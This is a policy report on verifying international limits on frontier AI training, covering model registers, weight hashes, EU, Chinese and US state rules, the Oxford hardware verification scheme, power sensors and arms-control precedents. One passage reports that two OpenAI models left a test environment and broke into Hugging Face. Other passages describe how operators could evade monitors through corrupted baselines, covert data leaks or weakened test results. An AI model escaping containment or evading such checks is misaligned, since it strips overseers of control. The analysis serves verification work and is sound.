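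Spending also leaves records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $441 million to secretly train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 while evading the draft treaty's limits, and several billion dollars for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Banks and auditors might notice a company spending that much through many small purchases. A government could hide $441 million in a secret military budget, so financial checks are probably much better at catching private developers than governments.

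Intercepting communications would reveal little about the training itself, because the chips exchange most of their data within the site and the operator can disconnect the internal network from outside networks.

Whistleblowers can report what images can't show, such as a building's purpose, but their value depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each insider had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 insiders would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year. With ten insiders, the chance would be under 10 percent. So whistleblowing, like satellite detection, becomes less reliable as sites get smaller. In practice, insiders influence one another, and a government that punishes leaks severely could keep even a large project secret.

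Inspectors can look for covert projects without waiting for someone to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists interviews with researchers and officials, lie detectors and sting operations among the possible methods. Interviews, which the draft treaty also proposes, seem the most practical, since inspectors could look into any leading engineers who had disappeared from public life. Lie detectors are unreliable, and a government would probably treat a foreign sting operation as espionage.

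## Registering high-risk models

A treaty would need a model register, a maintained record of AI models above a set threshold, to track which models a data center trained and where they went. Satellite images and electricity records can lead inspectors to a data center, but they do not show what happened to its models or which ones it trained. No international register exists. The nearest equivalents are reporting duties in the European Union, China, California and New York, which legislators wrote mainly to regulate companies, not governments that might cheat.

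### What an entry would hold

The table lists the entries a treaty would need. The two-week deadline follows European law and the 72-hour deadline follows New York's.

| Entry | Who files it | When | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and owners | Developer | Before training, and when ownership changes | Company records |
| Training computation | Developer | Estimate before training, total within two weeks of the end | Training records and chip capacity |
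| Site and chips | Data center operator | Before training | Chip register |
| Test results | Independent testers | Before anyone outside the project uses the model | A repeat of the tests |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Developer, with inspectors present | When training ends | The file itself |
| Authorized copies | Each site that holds them | Before the first copy arrives | Files at the site |
| Later modifications | Whoever makes them | Before the new version goes into use | The old and new files |
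| Theft or loss | Whoever held the copy | Within 72 hours | Access logs |

Inspectors can check entries against each other if different parties file them. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the data center operator reports that the run used 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the declared amount. Inspectors would then ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

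It would be more practical for the entry on authorized copies to list each site and the largest number of copies it may run than to list every copy, because a company with many users runs many copies at once and starts and stops them as demand changes. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold one copy with some room to spare, and a site with 10,000 H100s could run about 625 copies.

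### One terabyte on one drive

Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, which together weigh about 160 tonnes. A terabyte of data fits on one portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

A bigger difficulty is that checking the registered copies of a model won't show whether someone has made another. Random checks can reveal that a chip has been diverted because it is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

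An unregistered copy also needs little hardware. A trillion-parameter model fits on 16 H100s, a cluster just small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI draft treaty. If the owner rounds the weights to half a byte each, which usually makes the model slightly worse, one server with eight H100s is enough.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and monitoring that data center closely. One way to keep the weights in is to limit how much data can leave. A site that answers a million questions a day, at 4 kilobytes per answer, needs to send out only 4 gigabytes a day. If that were the limit, a thief who used all of it would need 250 days to get a terabyte out. But a service that answers a billion questions a day sends out a terabyte every six hours, so a limit would protect it far less. A limit also wouldn't stop an employee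 from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the site would need to search people at the door as well.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a register can't track who has them. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral could take down its download page, but it could not delete the copies on other people's drives. A register could still record the release date and the fingerprint of the published file.

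This limits what regulators can do. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that runs a model only on its own servers can carry out such an order by switching off access. With a model like Large 4, an order could stop official downloads and use by law-abiding companies, but little else. According to MIRI, no existing defense can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around rules trained into the model. A treaty would have to require permission before release, since later entries in the register could not undo a release.

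### What a fingerprint can prove

The fingerprint would be a hash, like the ones Shavit's chips would store, but calculated from the complete file of weights. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, and nobody has found two different files that give the same one.

A developer can register a model's hash, a string of 64 characters computed from the model file by a public procedure. If inspectors later run the same procedure on a file in a data center and get the same string, they can be practically certain that the two files are identical. At a gigabyte per second, the calculation takes about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file.

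This is especially useful for test results, because a developer could give testers a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI would require the tested weights to be verifiably the same as those used in training or deployment. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, though a government might be able to break that protection on existing chips.

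Even the smallest change to a file gives it a different hash, so a modified model no longer matches its entry. Companies change their files for ordinary reasons, such as rounding the weights to save memory or training the model a little further. A cheater could make even easier changes, such as swapping two of the model's internal units along with their connections, which changes the file but not what the model computes. Comparing hashes can therefore give strong evidence that two files are the same, but it can't show that two models are unrelated.

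Inspectors who have both models' weights can compare them directly. A little further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so the resemblance would be clear unless someone had deliberately scrambled them. If inspectors can only use the models, they can ask both the same unusual questions and compare the answers. Similar answers are weaker evidence, because a developer can train a new model on an older one's answers, and the two will respond alike even though their weights are unrelated.

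If developers report their changes honestly, the register could link each version of a model to the one before it. Each entry for a modified model would give the old hash, the new hash and a description of the change, and inspectors could repeat the change to confirm it. The chain would break at the first unreported version.

### The European duty to notify

The EU comes closest to registering models. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the company that provides the model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before training ends.

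The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the classification stands unless the Commission is persuaded. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must publish an up-to-date list of the models while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not require a fingerprint of the weights or a list of copies.

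The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

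These powers far exceed the EU's capacity to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

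The criticism about computation seems fair. A company that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but counted only 9 × 10²⁴ would conclude that its computation did not require it to notify anyone, and the Commission has no chip register to compare the figure with. Officials also do not learn from registration what a model does afterward. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

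### China's filings

China registers services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the filing must include the company's name, the type and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment, and a summary for publication. The company must report changes within ten working days.

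In practice, officials also review a generative AI service before its launch. The company submits its own test results, and officials put their own questions to the model. The tests focus on prohibited content, including political content, more than on whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes a list of services that have completed the process, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. Under Article 19, officials can inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms.

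China's review before launch is a stronger check than the EU's after-the-fact requests, but it is poorly suited to a treaty because the measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model for its own use, or for the army, without filing anything under these rules, no matter how much computation it used.

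### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A framework describes how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report accompanies each new model it releases.

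In California, developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. California does not require developers to register.

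New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, and earlier if ownership of the model changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

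The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The act does not require the statement to name any model, or to give its training computation, site or fingerprint. The transparency reports cover individual models, but they must mostly contain information a customer would want, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The office may set further reporting requirements, so it could ask for some of the missing details later.

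A treaty based on the act would need different definitions. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, but a theft of model weights counts as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty to report it. Under the act's definition of a "person", only nongovernmental bodies can be developers, so a state laboratory would be exempt. A developer that keeps a model inside the company doesn't have to publish a report on it, and only has to provide a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months.

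The act does not provide for inspectors to enter a data center or test a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to file the disclosure statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. That adds up to $365,000 over a year, or 0.07 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

New York's office is still very small. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. That day Governor Hochul launched a research center with $55 million in backing (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). The center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).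 A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

| System | What triggers the duty | Who receives reports | What the public can see | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, tested capability, or a Commission decision | European Commission | List of models | Document requests and evaluations |
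| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | List of services | Review before launch |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and transparency reports | Attorney general, whistleblowers |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ operations; also revenue, for registration | New office in the Department of Financial Services | List of developers, frameworks and transparency reports | Attorney general |

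### Computation, capability or use

A treaty would have to define which models are "high-risk" and so belong in the register. The best argument for defining them by the amount of computation used in training is that developers can estimate it before a run starts, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips available. A number is also harder to argue about than a judgment of danger. But computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, as MIRI acknowledges, and a large model for weather forecasting may be less dangerous than a small one for designing viruses.

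A model's tested capabilities are closer to what governments fear than the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, a model can count as a systemic risk because tests show "high impact capabilities", however much computation went into it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then someone may have copied it. MIRI also says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so a model may appear safe only because the testers did not run the right test. A developer who wants to avoid registration has a reason to make the model do badly on tests.

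The third option is to look at what people use the model for. In the AI Act, "high-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants, and the rules for those systems will apply only from December 2027. China's filing duty also depends on use. This approach makes sense for consumer protection, because a model that is harmless in a game can do harm in a hospital. But it suits a treaty badly, because a government can switch a model from translating documents to planning cyberattacks without changing its weights, and inspectors would have to read users' requests to notice.

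Computation seems the best test for who must register under a treaty. Capability tests would then determine which rules apply to each registered model. A model below the computation threshold should still be registered if tests show that it is dangerous. European law already works roughly like this.

An AI treaty should not copy New York's revenue test, because a laboratory with billions of dollars of investment but no product could train the world's most powerful model without counting as a large developer. It would have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but it would not have to register.

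### Why a fixed limit weakens

The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, stays fixed unless someone changes it. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the estimates given earlier, then matching a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the act entered into force in August 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. The developer of the newer model would have no duty to notify on grounds of computation, so some capable models would stay off the register. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more routine models over the limit, and the register fills up with models that are no longer especially capable.

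Later training also makes the count harder. The RAISE Act counts the original training run and any further training that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total passes 10²⁶ and the law applies. The outcome is less clear if one company publishes the weights and another does the further training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Three companies could each add 30 percent of the original computation without crossing that line, and the final model would have had 1.9 times the original amount.

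Even a complete count of training computation would miss some gains in capability, because a model can often solve harder problems if it does more computation while answering. Scher and Thiergart accept that international rules may eventually have to cover how developers run and refine models as well as the initial training.

Existing regulators have only begun to update their limits. The Commission planned to review its limit in 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models by other means (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026), although those criteria would catch a dangerous model below the limit.

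New York's limit is part of the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The new office can recommend amendments in its annual reports, the first of which is due in January 2028. By then, at the same rate of progress, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ when Hochul signed the act.

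## Checking a data center's work without reading it: the 2025 Oxford scheme

Most entries in a model register would rest on what the developer reports. Reruns like those in Shavit's design could test the reports, but few governments would hand a rival the files that inspectors need. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that equipment in each data center record hashes of the work as it happens. Computers in a second data center, which both sides trust, would check the full records against the hashes and release only a verdict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper in July 2025. Its 27 authors do not all agree with every claim in it.

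The 2025 Oxford scheme could produce the hashes in two ways. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine and produces a signed record of which code ran. The other adds narrow-purpose devices to the data center's network to hash the data that passes through it. Confidential computing could start sooner because recent chips already have it. The network devices would also work with older chips, and inspectors would not have to rely on records produced by the chips themselves. A data center could use both, so a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

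### One training run from start to finish

Suppose an American company wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. A treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and bans training on data about making biological weapons. Chinese inspectors want to know whether the run complies.

Before the run, inspectors from both countries check the machines and cables, install the devices, and leave cameras and seals behind. The company writes a training plan containing the data, code, settings and starting weights, and gives the inspectors a hash of the plan so that they can detect any later change.

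During the run, the devices continuously send hashes to the inspectors while the company stores the full data they were computed from. The inspectors wait until the hashes arrive, then choose at random which parts of the run to check. If the company knew the choice in advance, it could keep honest records only for those parts.

The company then sends the plan and the chosen records, encrypted, to the neutral data center. Computers there hash them and compare the results with the hashes the inspectors already hold. If the hashes match, the computers repeat the chosen parts of the training and search the data for banned material. The Chinese side can add its own tests without revealing their contents to the company. Both governments receive the result, and the computers erase everything else.

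| Stage | What the company sees | What the inspectors see | What the neutral data center holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Its own hall and the devices | Machines, cables and devices, but no data | Nothing |
| Training plan | The full plan | A hash of the plan | Nothing |
| Training | All data and weights | Hashes and their times | Nothing |
| Checking | The checking code, but not the secret tests | The checking code, but not the company's data | Both sides' data, which neither can read |
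| Result | The verdict | The verdict | Nothing, after erasure |

A forbidden training run could finish before anyone checked it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that the equipment encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, so that the company could not use the model until the inspectors handed over their key. An inspecting government could delay a rival's lawful product by withholding its key, so negotiators would probably want a deadline for releasing it.

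Human experts could examine the records if the automatic checks gave an unclear result. They would give the two governments only a yes or no answer to each question. But the experts would remember what they saw, so in the most sensitive cases they might have to spend years in isolation. Harack and colleagues think this extreme version would be unworkable in most situations.

### Why both sides must trust the equipment

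The company would worry that a device installed for a rival government was copying its secrets, while the inspectors would worry that someone had altered the device to record false hashes. Each side would have reason to reject results from equipment that only the other side had examined.

Inspecting a finished AI chip does not resolve this. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. In a destructive inspection, technicians would photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next. They would learn how that chip was built, but they could not prove that the others were identical.

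Random selection helps if a cheater has to alter many devices. Suppose a factory makes 200 devices and inspectors take 20 apart. They have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if the cheater altered 20, but only a 10 percent chance if the cheater altered one. Harack and colleagues accept that sampling cannot protect a system in which a single altered part would expose large amounts of secret data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assurance framework whose developers consider its highest level, which includes destructive testing, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

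Harack and colleagues therefore favor simple devices. Hashing network traffic does not require the most advanced circuits, so engineers from both countries could design the device together and watch it being made in an older factory. Microscopes can reliably image simple chips with large circuits. The two governments could also publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Making AI chips jointly would be much harder, because companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would have to reveal valuable trade secrets.

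Confidential computing lacks this protection. Nvidia did not design the version on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a government that runs its own data center has years of physical access to the chips.

A later design, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would remove the need for any processor that both sides trust. It places a gateway on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that only hashes leave. Both sides contribute to any random number the gateway needs, so neither controls the result. The two sides then mostly have to trust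 a few optical parts, which are much easier to examine than a processor. Guards and sensors would still have to ensure that the building had no other way to communicate.

### The data center in the middle

The neutral data center would probably be in a third country. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. Governments could build several centers in different countries to allow a second opinion and keep any one host from having too much influence.

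Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but they do not know whether such a facility is possible. They say no civilian AI data center is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. This one would hold two rivals' secrets, so other intelligence agencies would also want to break in. Disconnecting it from outside networks would make theft harder, but would also cut off the live camera and sensor feeds that each side needs to watch the other. The scheme depends on solving this problem.

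### What is verifiable, and how soon

Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can split training among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

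A design that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The table gives their judgments for six example agreements, where "today" means mid-2025.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
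| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

So existing hardware is enough for agreements to share or pool things, but not for a limit on training like the one in the MIRI draft treaty. Weapons remain difficult to check because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy, and an army can change a weapon's software after an inspection.

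Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and deploy the network devices in as little as several months. A crash program covering a few important data centers might take about a year, and broader coverage one to three years. New security features inside AI chips would take longer, because the new chips would have to replace those already in use. The one-year estimate looks optimistic, since it assumes strong political will and includes a neutral data center that may be impossible to secure. Harack and colleagues leave open what the network devices would cost at scale.

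### Six layers of checks

The same month, Baker and colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers how several methods could back one another up. Miles Brundage worked on both this paper and the Oxford design. The paper covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared process, that they have the required properties, that known data centers did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

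Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. The last column of the table lists other layers that might make up for each layer's main weakness.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed view of a chip's work | Chips may be insecure or their makers untrusted | Taps and sensors outside the chip |
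| Network taps | A record of data passing between existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Sensors that show unexplained activity |
| Analog sensors, with reruns of declared work | A check that declared work accounts for all chip use | Analysis methods remain unfinished | Taps that record the data itself |
| Whistleblower programs | Warnings from insiders, with little new technology | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Devices, which do not depend on loyalty |
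| Staff interviews | Answers to inspectors' own questions | Staff may lie successfully | Intelligence and device records |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without permission | Other states cannot easily check it | Interviews and device records |

Some of these layers could fail together. Taps and sensors both need a trusted group of computers to analyze their data, so if nobody can build one, both layers lose much of their value. A small, loyal group of cheaters could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. Taps and sensors would also miss a hidden building, because nobody would have installed them there, although Baker and colleagues say that a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone.

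Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the three hardware layers "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, so an early treaty would have to rely heavily on them.

### What researchers tested in 2026

The most detailed trial of an analog sensor appeared in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). Kimpson clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detection program to recognize permitted work, in this case idling and running a finished model, and to flag everything else. Inspectors using this method would not have to predict how a cheater might disguise training.

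The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a hall with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But the rate is based on a single alarm, which isn't enough to establish it. Inspectors could also concentrate on alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips. The trial also used a model with only 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

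Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the recordings leave out a permitted task, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the problem is obvious. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training on the chip, which exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to it.

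Kimpson summarizes two other 2026 studies that used examples to teach programs to recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent. Detection fell as low as 43 percent against disguises not included in the examples, but Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98 percent with a second test.

Even a perfect power meter could not replace reruns. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place. An operator might declare a harmless job, skip it and use the power for something else.

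Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated their gateway. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect commercial hardware to reach that speed and note that Google has processed 37 gigabits per second on one ordinary server. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts.

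The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data center, but it would not stop the work itself. Ordinary answers to users still have to pass through it, and an operator could hide information in the small differences that inspectors have to allow in reruns. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak. Researchers have already done this under fixed conditions, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for it in 2026.

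Nobody has built the gateway in hardware, a neutral data center that rival states trust, or a complete system that combines the two with sensors. The sensor trial is evidence that one part can work, but it covered only one chip.

### The cost to the data center

The neutral data center would need about 10,000 H100s to repeat 1 percent of the work of a million H100s, and checking everything would take as much computation as the original work. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a result without revealing the data behind it, could make reruns and the neutral data center unnecessary, but Harack and colleagues consider them far too slow for use at scale.

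How much the checks burden the operator's own systems depends on the method. Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips run at nearly normal speed when using confidential computing. The gateway would delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. Checking a model while it trains would be more of a burden, because the operator would have to either keep sending large files to another site or let the inspectors run tests on its own machines.

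The operator would also have to store all the data that was hashed. Under Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case assumptions, a site with 200,000 chips would send out about 7 petabytes a day. Most of that is repetitive formatting that compresses well, and they expect storage to be a negligible part of a data center's costs.

Repairs may be a bigger nuisance, since an inspector might have to watch whenever a technician opened a machine. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day at a site of that size, but a restart would fix many of them. At the replacement rate given earlier, technicians would swap only two or three chips a day, which one resident team of inspectors could easily supervise.

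### Work on undeclared chips

The devices record only what happens where they are installed. Harack and colleagues say the value of a flawless system that covered 80 percent of a state's chips would depend on the purpose of the agreement. For a limit on training, the remaining 20 percent could matter a great deal. If a state had a million H100s, the 200,000 outside the system could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half. Inspectors would have to find them through chip registers, satellites and intelligence, all of which have gaps.

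Governments would be especially reluctant to declare military chips, because an enemy could attack a known location. Harack and colleagues suggest putting these chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal each container, and the army could then move it to a secret place. The container would keep sending evidence of its work through the army's own network. If the signals stopped, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection.

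The inspectors would then know what the chips were doing but not their location. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Sensor readings might reveal the location, and technicians could not open the container to fix a fault. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues use, a container with 100 chips would have a hardware failure about every three weeks, so the army would have to keep spare chips inside or often take the container back to the inspectors.

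## Open or closed monitoring: who sees the data

Monitoring is open if its data or findings go to all parties or to the public, and closed if they stay with an inspectorate, the parties directly concerned or a sealed device. Negotiators would have to decide who sees each kind of data that an AI treaty collects. For example, an army could seal its chips in a container and hide the container, sharing evidence of the chips' work but not their location.

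The table lists the possible audiences, from the widest to the narrowest.

| Who sees the data | Example | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | New START | Total missiles, bombers and warheads |
| All treaty parties | Open Skies, the nuclear test ban | Aerial photographs, sensor readings |
| The two parties concerned | New START | Coordinates, site diagrams, identification numbers |
| An inspectorate | IAEA safeguards | Plant records and inspection results |
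| No person, beyond a device's verdict | The Oxford scheme | Whether a training run complied |

### What existing treaties share

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets members fly unarmed planes with cameras over one another's territory. It had 34 members in 2019 (Spitzer, 2019, *Cooperative transparency*). The treaty text, published by the Government of Canada, forbids the crew to transmit pictures during the flight. Both sides watch the film being sealed in a container, and their officials can watch a laboratory develop it. The observed country gets a copy, and every other member may request one. If Germany photographs a base in another member state, Norway can examine the same picture instead of relying on Germany's account.

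Sharing the pictures did not end disputes under the Open Skies Treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, critics of Russia's 2016 request to use digital cameras said that the cameras would give it better intelligence, while others replied that the advantage was small because every member could buy the images. Russia also refused flights over Chechnya and near its border with Georgia. The United States left the treaty in 2020, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024).

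The nuclear test ban has an even more open system. Its sensors already work, although IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the treaty was still not in force in September 2026. The treaty booklet from CTBTO (2023), the test ban organization, describes sensors for seismic waves, radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-pitched sounds in the air. An international data center analyzes the readings. Member states can get both the raw readings and the analysis, so their own scientists can check the center's work. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the center, to judge whether anyone has tested a bomb.

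The IAEA works much more privately. Its standard safeguards agreement bars the agency from sharing what it learns at a nuclear plant with other governments or the public. It may give specific details to its governing board and to staff who need them for their work. It can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board and the country both agree.

New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2010), allowed either government to publish both countries' totals, along with data on its own weapons. Neither could release coordinates, site diagrams or the numbers on individual missiles unless both agreed. The public could therefore see whether a declared total was under the limit of 1,550 warheads but could not check the list behind it.

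In these four treaties, fewer people see the data as inspectors get closer to secrets. Cameras on planes photograph what is outdoors, and seismometers detect vibrations that have already crossed a border, whereas IAEA inspectors read a plant's own records. An AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern, with many people seeing satellite images and almost nobody seeing data from inside a training run.

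### Satellite observation by appointment

Russia had stopped admitting inspectors well before New START expired. In *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), Morić and Korda propose using satellites instead. The inspecting government would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the other government would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. The other government could also uncover the front of a missile so that the inspecting government could count the warheads in satellite images. Each side would have a limited number of these checks a year.

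A government can show pictures from a commercial satellite to other countries and the public without exposing its spy satellites. In August 2019 Donald Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch. Amateurs used its angle and shadows to work out which satellite had probably taken it, and the picture also revealed that American satellites could see details of about 10 centimeters. A government whose only evidence of a violation is a classified picture like that has good reason not to disclose it.

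Commercial satellite pictures are easier to share, but even the best, which resolve about 30 centimeters, may not be sharp enough to prove a violation. In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps inside were missiles or protective seals. No satellite could distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. Other countries' satellites could also see into an open silo, so the two governments would agree on the time through a secure channel and keep the silo open only briefly.

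Morić and Korda expect this system to detect less cheating than visits do, at least at first, but it would disturb a base less, so governments might allow more checks. Visits had gaps too, because New START gave the host an hour before it had to lock down a base, and Russia often used that hour to drive mobile launchers away. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US government said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. So American officials trusted remote monitoring to catch a large violation, though nobody has tested whether it would.

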